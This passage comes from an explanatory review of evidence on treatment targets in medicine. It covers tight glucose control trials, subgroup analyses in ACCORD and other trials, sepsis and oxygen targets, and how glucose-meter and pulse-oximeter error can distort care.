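Nearly all the extra deaths were cardiovascular, with 345 under tight control and 269 under conventional control. Finfer and colleagues suggest that lowering glucose with insulin might harm the heart and blood vessels, but they had not designed the trial to test this and could not say whether the lower glucose, the extra insulin, the hypoglycemia or something else had caused the extra deaths.

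Doctors soon moved to looser targets. In 2010 a panel of French-speaking specialists advised keeping glucose below 180 mg/dL and avoiding large swings (Ichai and Preiser, 2010, *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*).

### Explaining the conflict

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference between Leuven and NICE-SUGAR. The risk of death under the strict target was about 0.66 times that of the comparison group in Leuven and 1.10 times in NICE-SUGAR. If the true effects were equal, a gap this wide would arise about three times in a thousand. (Leuven's early stop makes the gap look more impressive than it is, and the two trials counted deaths over different periods.)

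Differences between the patients don't explain well why the two trials' results differed either. Leuven's patients were mostly surgical, so if patient type were the reason, surgical patients in NICE-SUGAR should have benefited too. Instead, their odds of death were 31% higher under the strict target, compared with 7% higher for medical patients, although the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

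Feeding is a more likely explanation for the difference between the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR results. Leuven's patients received 200 to 300 grams of glucose a day through a vein when they arrived, and were then fed through a vein, a tube or both. NICE-SUGAR patients got most of their calories through feeding tubes. *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care* (Mazeraud, Polito and Annane, 2014) puts average intake at about 20 kilocalories per kilogram a day in Leuven and 11 in NICE-SUGAR. Strict control in Leuven may therefore have protected patients from glucose that their doctors were giving them. The Leuven group later found that patients recovered faster when doctors delayed intravenous feeding.

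Some evidence goes against this account. Among Leuven's long-stay patients, strict control roughly halved the death rate both in those who got some food by tube (from 18.8% to 10.2%) and in those who got it only by vein (from 22.3% to 11.1%). But all of them had received intravenous glucose at the start. Mazeraud and colleagues also point out that the comparison group in Leuven died at about the rate that a standard risk score for heart surgery predicted, so the glucose was not obviously causing extra deaths.

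The comparison groups also had different targets. Glucose levels in the two Leuven groups differed by 50 mg/dL, while those in NICE-SUGAR differed by only 27. If high glucose is harmful mostly above about 180 mg/dL, NICE-SUGAR's comparison patients were already fairly safe, and stricter control could help them little. This could explain why strict control showed no benefit in NICE-SUGAR, but not why more patients died under it.

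Some of the extra deaths might have come from the way hospitals gave the insulin. Gunst, Mebis and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, contrast Leuven's extensively trained nurses and steady infusions with NICE-SUGAR's unvalidated protocol, which allowed sudden doses of insulin and potentially inaccurate glucose meters. Greet Van den Berghe, who led the Leuven trials, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a defence of her earlier results.

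The trials poorly fit the most popular explanation for the deaths, which is hypoglycemia. In the first Leuven trial, 5.1% of strictly treated patients had a severe episode, not far below NICE-SUGAR's 6.8%, yet fewer of them died than in the comparison group. In the second Leuven trial, 18.7% had a severe episode, with no clear increase in deaths. NICE-SUGAR's strict group had 191 more patients with severe hypoglycemia than the comparison group, and 78 more deaths. To explain all the extra deaths, severe episodes would have had to kill about two in five of those additional patients. That seems too many, though milder or undetected episodes could have contributed to the deaths, and the same is possible in ACCORD.

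Illness can lower glucose even in patients who aren't given insulin. Bagshaw, Bellomo and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome*, studied 66,184 admissions in Australia and New Zealand between 2000 and 2005, when fewer than one in ten units there had adopted strict control. Patients whose glucose fell below 81 mg/dL on the first day had 36% higher odds of dying in the hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were, and the risk rose as glucose fell further. Since few of these patients were under strict control, low glucose was probably largely a sign of how sick they were.

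### The pooled patient data

If a strict target helped some patients and harmed others, trials with different mixtures of patients would disagree. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the individual records of 14,171 participants in 20 trials to look for such groups. In the hospital, 27.3% of patients under strict control died, compared with 26.8% under conventional control (risk ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07). Severe hypoglycemia was 3.38 times as common under strict control (2.99 to 3.83). The meta-analysis found no subgroup that benefited and no clear difference between subgroups in the effect on deaths.

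This result makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely. It is also a little more reassuring than NICE-SUGAR, because the interval excludes a 10% increase in risk. However, 18 other eligible trials, which had slightly more than half of all the patients, did not supply individual records. The pooled trials used many different protocols, so their average cannot show what strict control would do if it rarely caused hypoglycemia.

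### TGC-Fast

In the TGC-Fast trial, the Leuven group and colleagues at two other Belgian hospitals randomly assigned 9,230 patients to a blood glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL or to a looser approach, in which nurses gave insulin only if glucose stayed above 215 mg/dL. Neither group received intravenous feeding in the first week.

The main safety measure was LOGIC-Insulin, a program that recommends an insulin dose and a time for the next blood test, usually one to four hours later. It uses the recent trend in glucose and insulin, drugs such as steroids, and any change in feeding. In Leuven, 62% of the episodes of severe low blood glucose that followed a stable period had occurred when someone interrupted tube feeding without reducing the insulin enough. Nurses could overrule the program. They gave insulin only as a continuous infusion, and while a patient had an arterial line they measured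 glucose in arterial blood with a laboratory-type analyzer.

Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU*, report a median morning glucose of 107 mg/dL in the strict group and 140 mg/dL in the loose group. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in 47 patients (1.0%) in the strict group and 31 (0.7%) in the loose group. By 90 days, 10.5% of the strict group and 10.1% of the loose group had died, a relative risk of 1.04 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17), according to The Bottom Line's *TGC-Fast*. Both groups needed intensive care for about the same length of time.

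The strict group did have fewer kidney problems. Severe kidney injury occurred in 7.2% of these patients and 8.6% of the others, and dialysis or a similar treatment was started in 4.7% and 5.8%. Gunst and colleagues tested several secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so these differences could be due to chance. The benefit is more believable because the first Leuven trial found a similar one, but NICE-SUGAR did not.

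### Comparing the three trials

If normal glucose saved many lives and hypoglycemia had been hiding the benefit, more patients should have survived under the strict target in TGC-Fast. The trial's confidence interval allows at most about an 8% reduction in the risk of death, far less than the 34% reduction found in the Leuven trial. A large hidden benefit is therefore very unlikely for patients who do not get early intravenous feeding.

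It is unclear whether the safer method removed the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR. The risk of death was about 10% higher under the strict target in that trial, and TGC-Fast's confidence interval includes an increase of that size. Chance could easily explain the difference between the risk ratios, which were 1.10 in NICE-SUGAR and 1.04 in TGC-Fast. Severe hypoglycemia in the strict group clearly fell, from 6.8% to 1.0%, but nobody can yet show that the extra deaths fell too. The results are consistent with harm in NICE-SUGAR and none in TGC-Fast, but also with a small harm in both.

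Much besides hypoglycemia differed between the trials. The strict group comes first in each pair of results:

| | Leuven, 2001 | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | TGC-Fast, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548, mostly surgical | 6,104, surgical and medical | 9,230, surgical and medical |
| Hospitals | 1 | 42 | 3 |
| Early feeding | Intravenous glucose, then vein or tube | Mostly by tube | None by vein for a week |
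| Loose group got insulin above (mg/dL) | 215 | 180 | 215 |
| Morning glucose (mg/dL) | 103 v. 153 | 118 v. 145 | 107 v. 140 |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 5.1% v. 0.8% | 6.8% v. 0.5% | 1.0% v. 0.7% |
| Deaths | 7.2% v. 10.9% in the hospital | 27.5% v. 24.9% at 90 days | 10.5% v. 10.1% at 90 days |

Patients in TGC-Fast were much less likely to die than those in NICE-SUGAR, whichever glucose target they were assigned. Intensive care had also had a decade or more to improve between the trials. The comparison between them is therefore observational, even though each trial was randomized.

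TGC-Fast does not prove that Leuven's result was wrong, either. Patients in its comparison group were started on insulin at the same high glucose level as those in Leuven's, but their morning glucose was only 140, probably because they were not getting glucose through a vein. Strict control may have saved lives in Leuven by undoing the effects of intravenous feeding, and doctors may since have achieved the same thing more simply by feeding patients less in the first week.

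A cleaner experiment would randomize both the target and the method. Patients given the strict or loose target would be assigned to either the software or an older protocol, which would show directly whether the safer method changed the target's effect on deaths. One group has tried this kind of design with feeding, combining strict or loose glucose control with normal or reduced calories. Mazeraud and colleagues report that deaths did not differ between the groups, but that the trial was too small and did not achieve its treatment goals.

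## Did one target suit some patients and harm others?

ACCORD's doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in more than 5,000 people whose diabetes differed a great deal. Some of them probably responded better than others to the same dose of a drug. The shared target also gave doctors a reason to prescribe far more treatment to some patients than to others. With either difference, the average effect could be small even if some patients were seriously harmed. But investigators have had little success predicting which patients a strict target will harm, and other trials did not confirm their most striking findings from ACCORD.

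### The same target, different doses

Suppose a drug lowers HbA1c in proportion to its dose, and the harm from its side effects grows with the square of the dose. A patient who responds half as well as another needs twice the dose to reach the same target, and suffers four times the harm. If each unit of the drug lowers HbA1c by r points, lowering it by F points requires a dose of F/r, which causes harm of kF²/r², where k is a constant.

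In the invented figures below, each one-point reduction in HbA1c prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and a dose of d units of the drug causes 2d² deaths per 1,000. Each unit lowers HbA1c by one point in good responders and by half a point in poor responders.

| Patients and rule | Dose | Fall in HbA1c | Deaths prevented | Deaths from the drug | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good responders, fixed dose | 2 | 2 points | 20 | 8 | saves 12 |
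| Poor responders, fixed dose | 2 | 1 point | 10 | 8 | saves 2 |
| Good responders, target 2 points lower | 2 | 2 points | 20 | 8 | saves 12 |
| Poor responders, target 2 points lower | 4 | 2 points | 20 | 32 | costs 12 |

Poor responders benefit less than good ones from the fixed dose, but with the shared target, more of them die because of the extra drug. If half the patients are poor responders, a trial of the target would find no effect on deaths. The best dose in this model is 2.5 units for a good responder and half that, 1.25 units, for a poor one, but to reach the target, doctors have to give poor responders twice as much as good ones.

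A patient who starts further from the target has a similar problem. A drop from 9% to 6% is twice as large as a drop from 7.5% to 6%, so it takes twice the dose and does four times the harm, while the benefit doubles.

All this depends on harm growing faster than the dose. If the drug killed 4 per 1,000 for each unit, treating poor responders to the target would still save 4 more lives than it took. Nobody has measured how harm grows with dose for the drug combinations in ACCORD, and C.E. DOSE, the trial designed to randomize the dose of epoetin, ended with nearly equal doses across its groups.

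Some evidence suggests a physical reason why certain ACCORD patients responded badly. A summary from the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2015) describes a comparison between patients who had severe hypoglycemia and never got their HbA1c below 6%, and patients who got below 6% without such an episode. The odds of having been short of insulin at the start were about 23 times as high in the first group. Comparing the worst and best cases exaggerates the link, but the link makes sense because someone who makes almost no insulin depends on injections, and an injected dose keeps working even if she skips a meal.

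At a 2009 conference, Rury Holman of the University of Oxford asked how doctors could tell when to stop treating a patient aggressively. Matthew Riddle, an ACCORD investigator, answered that they probably know within six months whether a patient will succeed, and should back off if the patient is struggling (Johnson, 2009, *Intensive Glucose Lowering*). This was only Riddle's opinion, but such a rule would limit the dose for poor responders. Edward Boyko's proposed trial, which would move half of these patients to a looser target, could test it.

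### Which ACCORD patients died

Unlike the HbA1c that patients reached, their characteristics before treatment cannot depend on how well they responded to it. *Effect of intensive compared with standard glycemia treatment strategies on mortality* (2010) reports that three of them predicted how strict treatment affected deaths:

- Among patients who reported neuropathy (nerve damage), the strict group died at nearly twice the rate of the standard group (hazard ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.41 to 2.69). Among the rest the ratio was 0.99.
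- Among those with an HbA1c above 8.5% it was 1.64 (1.22 to 2.22), and at lower levels it was 1.00.
- Among aspirin users it was 1.45 (1.13 to 1.85), and among nonusers 0.96.

The investigators chose these comparisons after the trial. The P value for the neuropathy difference was 0.0008, which would remain significant after a standard correction for about 60 tests. The P values for HbA1c and aspirin were 0.04 and 0.03, and neither would remain significant after a correction for two tests. Age, duration of diabetes and earlier heart disease made no difference, though the investigators had expected them to. Riddle suggested that aspirin use might be a sign of heart disease, but that explanation is weak if recorded heart disease did not predict harm.

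Hempe and colleagues (2015) used a different characteristic, the hemoglobin glycation index, which is a patient's measured HbA1c minus the HbA1c predicted from her fasting glucose. In one version for ACCORD, the predicted value is 6.8 plus 0.009 times fasting glucose in mg/dL. A patient with a fasting glucose of 150 has a predicted HbA1c of 8.15%, so if her measured HbA1c is 9.0%, her index is +0.85. They found that strict treatment raised deaths only in the third of patients with the highest index. They suspected that doctors who base such a patient's treatment on her HbA1c give her more drugs than her blood glucose requires.

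*Characteristics Associated With Decreased or Increased Mortality Risk From Glycemic Therapy* (Basu, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) used a program to search for combinations of characteristics. The program used one random part of the data to choose how to divide the patients and another to refine the cut-off values, and repeated this 4,000 times. This produced four groups defined by the glycation index, body mass index (BMI) and age. Patients with an index of 0.44 or more made up a quarter of the total but accounted for nearly three quarters of the net excess deaths. In the youngest and leanest group, strict treatment appeared to save lives.

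### Tests in other trials

Three of the same researchers then applied the four groups to VADT, the trial in American veterans, and did not find the same pattern (Raghavan, Josey and colleagues, 2021, *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effects based on causal forests*). The figures are percentage-point differences in the risk of death, and a positive figure means more deaths under strict treatment.

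| Patients before treatment | ACCORD (95% interval) | VADT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Index below 0.44, BMI below 30, under 61 | −2.3 (−4.5 to −0.2) | +2.2 (−6.0 to 10.4) |
| Index below 0.44, BMI below 30, 61 or over | +0.7 (−1.6 to 3.1) | +3.4 (−7.3 to 14.2) |
| Index below 0.44, BMI 30 or over | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.1) | +2.4 (−2.9 to 7.7) |
| Index 0.44 or over | +3.7 (1.5 to 6.0) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.1) |

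VADT was too small to settle the matter. The group that seemed to benefit in ACCORD had only 140 members in VADT. Even in the high-index group, chance alone would produce a gap between the trials at least as wide as the one observed about one time in 20. When Raghavan and colleagues reweighted VADT's patients to resemble ACCORD's, the trend looked more like ACCORD's, but every interval included zero.

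ADVANCE was a much stronger test, with over 11,000 patients, and its result was the opposite of ACCORD's. Van Steen, Woodward and colleagues (2018) found in *Haemoglobin glycation index and risk for diabetes-related complications* that strict treatment reduced deaths in the third of patients with the highest index (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.61 to 0.91) and not in the others. They advised against using the index to guide treatment. Baseline HbA1c did not predict the effect on deaths, and *The Effects of Intensive Glycemic Control on Clinical Outcomes* found the same for both HbA1c and cardiovascular risk.

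Unequal doses might explain part of the disagreement. ADVANCE had a less extreme target and its patients started closer to it, so poor responders needed less extra treatment to reach it. That could explain why the high-index patients were not harmed, but not why a quarter fewer of them died. Unless the different drugs in ADVANCE were responsible, at least one of the two findings is probably due to chance.

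Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, pooled data from the ACCORD and VADT trials and looked for groups of patients in whom strict treatment had different effects on heart attacks and strokes. In one relatively healthy group, all under 61, strict treatment reduced these events in both trials. Two other groups seemed to be harmed, but neither had clearly more events under strict treatment in both trials. Even the trials' agreement on the benefit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used data from both trials to define the groups.

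Some subgroup results are unreliable for the simpler reason that treatment affected which subgroup patients fell into. In *Glycemic control, HbA1c variability, and major cardiovascular adverse outcomes*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2023) grouped ACCORD's patients by how much their HbA1c varied during the trial. Strict treatment seemed to more than double the death rate where HbA1c varied most (2.20, 1.66 to 2.92) and to make little difference where it varied least. But strictly treated patients made up 63% of the least variable group and 35% of the most variable one, so comparisons within each group were no longer randomized. The strictly treated patients who still had large swings may have been the sickest.

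Guidelines moved to individual HbA1c targets anyway, ranging from below 6.5% to below 8.5%. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* (Orsi, Bonora and colleagues, 2020) followed 15,656 Italian patients and gave each a goal of 6.5% plus half a percentage point for each of four risks: age over 70, more than ten years of diabetes, advanced complications and severe other illness. Patients well below their own goal died slightly more often if they took drugs that can cause hypoglycemia (1.10, 1.01 to 1.22), but not otherwise. Doctors tend to prescribe those drugs to older and sicker patients, so this is weak evidence that low HbA1c did harm. A better argument for looser targets in frail patients is that strict control took more than ten years to reduce deaths in UKPDS, and many frail patients will not live that long.

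### Sepsis protocols in different hospitals

The same targets can also have different effects in different hospitals. In 2001, Rivers and colleagues tested a six-hour protocol for severe sepsis against standard care in 263 patients at one American hospital. Doctors gave fluid until the pressure in the large veins reached a set range, then gave drugs to raise blood pressure. If the blood returning to the heart still carried too little oxygen, they gave blood or dobutamine. Under the protocol, 30.5% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 46.5% under standard care.

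Three larger trials found no such benefit. In ProCESS (2014), a US trial, 21.0% of patients died under the protocol and 18.9% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corresponding death rates were 18.6% and 18.8% in ARISE (2014), mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and 29.5% and 29.2% in ProMISe (2015), in England. By then, doctors were giving most patients early antibiotics and fluids anyway. In the first six hours of ProCESS, patients got 2.8 liters of fluid under the protocol and 2.3 under usual care.

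Andrews and colleagues (2017) tested a simpler version in 212 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure at a hospital in Lusaka, Zambia. About 90% of the patients had HIV. Under the protocol, doctors gave fluid while watching the neck veins, breathing and blood oxygen, and added dopamine or blood if needed. In the hospital, 48.1% of patients died under the protocol and 33.0% under usual care, a difference of 15.1 percentage points (2.0 to 28.3).

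A gap as wide as the one between this result and the three null trials would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. FEAST, a 2011 trial in 3,141 severely ill African children, makes chance a less likely explanation. About 10.5% of the children who got rapid infusions of fluid died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not.

In Lusaka, few patients could get a ventilator if fluid collected in their lungs, and many had other serious infections. The protocol also changed treatment more in Lusaka than in ProCESS. Patients on it got a median of 3.5 liters of fluid in six hours, against 2.0 under usual care. The extra deaths could have come from the patients' other illnesses, the hospital's limited resources or the amount of fluid, and one trial in one hospital is not enough to separate these causes.

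### Individual targets in intensive care

In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the best target for each patient. They trained a model on PILOT, an American trial that compared blood oxygen targets, and tested it on ICU-ROX, a trial from Australia and New Zealand. The predicted effect of a lower target varied by patient, from a 27-percentage-point decrease in the risk of death to a 34-point increase. Patients with brain injuries tended to do better with lower targets, while those with sepsis tended to do better with higher ones.

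In ICU-ROX, patients tended to survive more often when they were randomly assigned to the oxygen target that the model predicted would be better for them (P = 0.02). Buell and colleagues estimated that giving each patient the target predicted to be better for them would have reduced mortality by 6.4 percentage points (1.9 to 10.9). This is better evidence than most subgroup findings because the model was tested on a separate trial. But the two trials defined low and high oxygen differently, and a 6.4-point reduction would be very large for intensive care.

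UK-ROX (2025) assigned 16,500 British patients on ventilators to a low oxygen target or usual care. After 90 days, 35.4% of the low-target group and 34.9% of the usual-care group had died. Oxygen in this range could have made no difference to anyone, or large benefits to some patients could have offset large harms to others. Mega-ROX, a 40,000-patient trial, planned for the second possibility by stating in advance that patients might do better with less oxygen after a cardiac arrest and with more in sepsis.

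A direct test would randomly assign patients to an individual target or a standard one, and investigators have tried this for glucose. *Glycemic control in critically ill patients with or without diabetes* supports individual targets with observational data from 52,107 American patients. The odds of death were three times as high at an average glucose of 140 mg/dL as at 100 among people without diabetes, but only 14% higher among people with diabetes, so a looser target looks reasonable for the latter group. But the investigators who set each patient's target from their HbA1c stopped their trial early because a benefit had become unlikely and there was a risk of hypoglycemia. Investigators who pooled the records of 20 trials had not identified any group that benefited from strict control either.

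### How often subgroup findings hold up

Subgroup findings fail so often partly because trials are too small to test them reliably. If investigators split a trial into two equal halves, the estimate in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients. With ACCORD's 460 deaths, the estimated hazard ratio in one half would have to be about 1.44 times the ratio in the other for the 95% confidence interval to exclude equality. A smaller true difference can reach that threshold only if the trial overestimates it by chance.

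Searching many subgroups also makes false findings likely. ISIS-2 (1988), which found that aspirin clearly saved lives after heart attacks, divided its 17,187 patients by star sign to illustrate this. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra.

Wallach and colleagues (2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 randomized trials. Only 46 had statistical support in the original trial. Researchers later tried to confirm five of those 46 and failed each time. Five is a small number, and nobody had tried to confirm the other 41.

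Without good evidence otherwise, it is usually safer to assume that a treatment changes everyone's risk by the same proportion. On that assumption, a treatment that cuts risk by 21% prevents about 4 events per 100 patients whose risk is 20%, and about 1 per 100 patients whose risk is 5%. However, Duan, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Value of Predicting Individual Treatment Effects for Intensive Blood Pressure Therapy*, concluded that the benefit of stricter blood pressure treatment may not simply follow a patient's risk.

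### Blood pressure in people with diabetes

For years, a systolic blood pressure below 120 mm Hg seemed a clear example of a target that suited some patients and not others. SPRINT, which excluded people with diabetes, had favored that target, while ACCORD's blood pressure trial in people with diabetes had not. Many doctors therefore concluded that people with diabetes responded differently.

ACCORD's result only weakly supported that conclusion. The hazard ratio for its main cardiovascular outcome was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.06, which includes SPRINT's figure of 0.75. The trial failed to show a benefit but did not rule one out.

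BPROAD (2024) repeated the comparison in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes in China, with nearly twice as many cardiovascular events as ACCORD's blood pressure trial. After a year, systolic pressure averaged about 122 in the strict group and 133 in the other. The strict group had 21% fewer cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.79, 0.69 to 0.90), close to SPRINT's result. Unlike ACCORD, BPROAD counted heart failure in its main outcome, but the strict group also had clearly fewer strokes.

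Deaths from any cause hardly differed between BPROAD's groups, so neither trial in people with diabetes has reproduced SPRINT's lower mortality. Diabetes might be the reason, but stopping SPRINT early may have exaggerated its benefit. The true difference between patients with and without diabetes may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

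## How much harm came from measuring the marker wrongly?

Measurement error probably contributed to the harm from tight glucose control in intensive care, but no trial has isolated how many deaths it caused. Doctors adjust treatment to the reading, so a wrong reading can lead to a wrong dose. Some bedside glucose meters had errors as wide as the target range. In other areas of medicine, the main consequence of measurement error is that the same target can mean different things for different patients or clinics.

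### What each kind of error does

If a nurse adjusts insulin until the meter reads 100 mg/dL and the meter's errors are random, the patient's true glucose averages about 100 but varies around it, because the nurse gives too much insulin after a falsely high reading and too little after a falsely low one. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error.

If the meter always reads 20 too high, the true glucose settles at 80, and repeating the test on the same meter won't reveal the problem. (A constant bias is harmless in an AI's reward model, because training depends only on differences between scores.)

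Bias can also differ between groups. A meter might read 20 too high in half of patients and 20 too low in the other half. Its average error would be zero, so it could pass an accuracy check, but patients treated to a reading of 100 would end up with true values of 80 or 120.

### A reading of 100

We can estimate how often random error hides a dangerously low glucose by assuming that the errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that the nurse knows nothing about the patient's glucose except the reading. The true value then follows a normal distribution centered on the reading, with the same standard deviation as the errors.

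If the meter's error has a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL and the meter reads 100, a true glucose of 60 is two standard deviations below the reading. The chance that the true value is below 60 is about 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 10, then 60 is four standard deviations below the reading and the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Halving the standard deviation therefore makes a true value below 60 about 700 times less likely at that reading.

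| Reading (mg/dL) | Constant bias | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that true glucose is below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 20 | 2.3% |
| 100 | None | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | Reads 20 too high | 10 | 2.3% |
| 140 | None | 20 | 0.003% |

Raising the reading from 100 to 140 reduces the risk as much as halving the meter's error does. So even if nurses use identical meters in both groups of a trial, the errors can do much more harm in the group with the tighter target, where patients are closer to a dangerous level.

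The assumption that the nurse knows nothing else makes a large difference. Suppose true glucose on the ward averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, the same as the meter's error. A reading of 100 is then probably too low. The best estimate of the true value is 110, and the chance that it is below 60 drops to about 2 in 10,000. Likewise, a reading of 160 is probably too high. The best estimate is 140, so a nurse who doses for 160 will tend to give too much insulin. Earlier readings from the same patient can help correct some of this error, and the software in TGC-Fast used them.

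### Glucose meters in intensive care

Manufacturers designed most bedside meters for people managing diabetes at home. According to ADLM's *Scientific Short*, an article from a laboratory medicine association, the usual standards required 95% of results above 75 mg/dL to be within 20% of the reference value. At 100 mg/dL, the errors of an unbiased meter that barely met this standard would have a standard deviation of about 10 mg/dL, which is fairly safe in the example above.

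Meters were less accurate in critically ill patients. *Comparison of Glucose Point-of-Care Values With Laboratory Values in Critically Ill Patients* (2009) found a bias of 8.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 13.7 mg/dL for fingerstick samples. A fifth of the meter's values differed from the laboratory's by more than 20 mg/dL. If the bias was upward, then under the assumptions in the example, the true glucose would be below 60 about 1.1% of the time when the meter read 100, compared with about 0.2% without the bias.

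*Accuracy of Blood Glucose Measurement and Blood Glucose Targets* (Eerdekens, Rex and Mesotten, 2020) describes several reasons for the poor results. Critically ill patients often have swollen tissue and take drugs that narrow their blood vessels, so blood from a fingertip may not match blood from an artery. Anemia also made older meters read too high, which could hide low glucose.

In one reviewed study, fewer than 60% of fingerstick results were within 20% of the laboratory's value, and when glucose was low, only 26% were. Fingerstick readings were too high on average at all glucose levels. When the meter was used with arterial blood, the share within 20% rose to 70% overall and 55% when glucose was low, so much of the error came from the blood sample.

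Measurement error grew when staff used several methods on the same patient. Eerdekens and colleagues cite a comparison by Duncan Young in which the 95% interval for a reading was 14.4 mg/dL with a blood gas analyzer (a laboratory-type machine kept on the ward), 37.8 with a strip meter, and 50.4 when staff mixed methods. The strict target range of 80 to 110 is only 30 mg/dL wide, so staff using a strip meter often could not tell whether a patient was inside it.

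High correlations with the laboratory made some meters seem more accurate than they were. Across all glucose levels, one older meter's readings explained 97% of the variation in the reference values, but within the strict target range they explained only 66%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because the same error lowers the percentage more when the true values are close together. But doctors who aim for a narrow range need to tell such values apart.

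A reading can also be wrong because it is out of date. If glucose is falling by 60 mg/dL an hour, a reading that was correct 12 minutes ago is now 12 mg/dL too high. In hospitals that used a computerized insulin protocol with a target of about 80 to 110 mg/dL, repeat tests more than 12 minutes late were an important contributor to 67% of hypoglycemic events, according to *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*.

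### Simulations of meter error

Simulations let researchers change a meter's accuracy while keeping everything else the same. In *Quality Specifications for Glucose Meters* (2001), Boyd and Bruns generated random true glucose values, added meter errors and looked up the insulin dose for both the true and the measured value. With a total error of 5%, about 8 to 23% of doses were wrong, depending on the dosing rules and glucose range, and with 10%, 16 to 45% were wrong.

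Most wrong doses are only slightly wrong. In *Glucose Meter Performance Criteria for Tight Glycemic Control Estimated by Simulation Modeling*, Karon, Boyd and Klee (2010) simulated meter error on 29,920 glucose values from patients under tight control at one institution. Errors of one step in the dosing table were common at every accuracy level they tried. Errors of three or more steps, which are the most likely to cause hypoglycemia, were infrequent unless the simulation allowed the meter a total error of 20%, the limit in the standards at the time.

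In *Modeling of Effect of Glucose Sensor Errors on Insulin Dosage*, Van Herpe, De Moor and colleagues (2014) added errors to the real readings of 149 intensive care patients and recalculated what LOGIC-Insulin, the program later used in TGC-Fast, would have recommended. They defined total error as the size of the bias plus 1.96 times the standard deviation, both as percentages. With intermittent blood tests, the program made no acutely life-threatening recommendations when the total error was 15.7% or less. To keep potentially life-threatening recommendations below 1 in 10,000, the total error had to be about 9% or less. By the same formula, the fingerstick readings in the 2009 comparison had a total error of about 36% at a glucose of 100.

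Continuous sensors could be less accurate than intermittent tests and still be safe, partly because the program averaged the last ten minutes of readings. But averaging does not remove bias, and readings that were consistently too high were the main cause of the most dangerous recommendations with these sensors.

A wrong dose does not always cause hypoglycemia, and Van Herpe and colleagues did not simulate how a patient's glucose would respond to the changed doses. *Glucose control in the intensive care unit* simulated hypoglycemia itself under three hospital protocols, including NICE-SUGAR's. Hypoglycemia was no more frequent and lasted no longer with a continuous sensor than with intermittent blood tests, as long as the sensor's average error was no more than 10%. The choice of protocol affected glucose control more than sensor error did, so a better dosing rule might have helped NICE-SUGAR's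 patients more than a better meter.

Meter bias can also make a patient's HbA1c look better. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* simulated 100 adults with type 1 diabetes for 30 days on each of 43 meters, with 30 repetitions. Constant bias moved HbA1c in the opposite direction and also affected the estimated rate of severe hypoglycemia. People whose meters read high take more insulin than they need, which lowers their HbA1c, so a doctor who looked only at HbA1c might conclude that the faulty meter was helping.

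### Pulse oximeters and skin color

Pulse oximeters are the clearest example of bias that differs between groups. An oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the devices tend to read too high in people with darker skin when their oxygen is low.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92 to 96%, a range most doctors would accept, the blood test showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Among patients from many other American intensive care units, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Race is a rough substitute for skin color, so these figures may understate the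 difference between very dark and very light skin.

Later studies found that the bias affected treatment. Gottlieb and colleagues (2022) studied 3,069 intensive care patients and found that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less oxygen than white patients. Differences in oximeter error appeared to account for this. Among patients with COVID-19, Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that oximeters missed low oxygen in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of white patients. Doctors also took longer to recognize that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment.

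These studies do not show how many patients died because of the bias, but the bias matters for trials of oxygen targets. Clinicians in UK-ROX aimed for an oximeter reading of 88 to 92% in the low-target group. A patient whose device reads four points too high would have a true saturation of 84 to 88%. If such patients were a small minority, harm to them would barely change the trial's average result. Testing arterial blood avoids this error. Adding a fixed correction for each racial group would not solve the problem, because the error also varies widely within groups.

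### HbA1c and average glucose

HbA1c is an indirect measure of glucose, and two people with the same average glucose can have different HbA1c. For an HbA1c of 7%, the American Diabetes Association lists an average glucose of 154 mg/dL, with a range of 123 to 185. Part of the variation comes from how long red blood cells live. Longer-lived cells have more time to collect glucose, so HbA1c is higher at the same glucose level.

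Some of these differences are associated with ancestry. Bergenstal and colleagues (2017) had 104 Black and 104 white people with type 1 diabetes wear glucose sensors for up to 12 weeks. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 percentage points higher in the Black participants (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6). That corresponds to about 11 mg/dL of glucose, so if doctors treat everyone to the same HbA1c, Black patients will on average have somewhat lower glucose.

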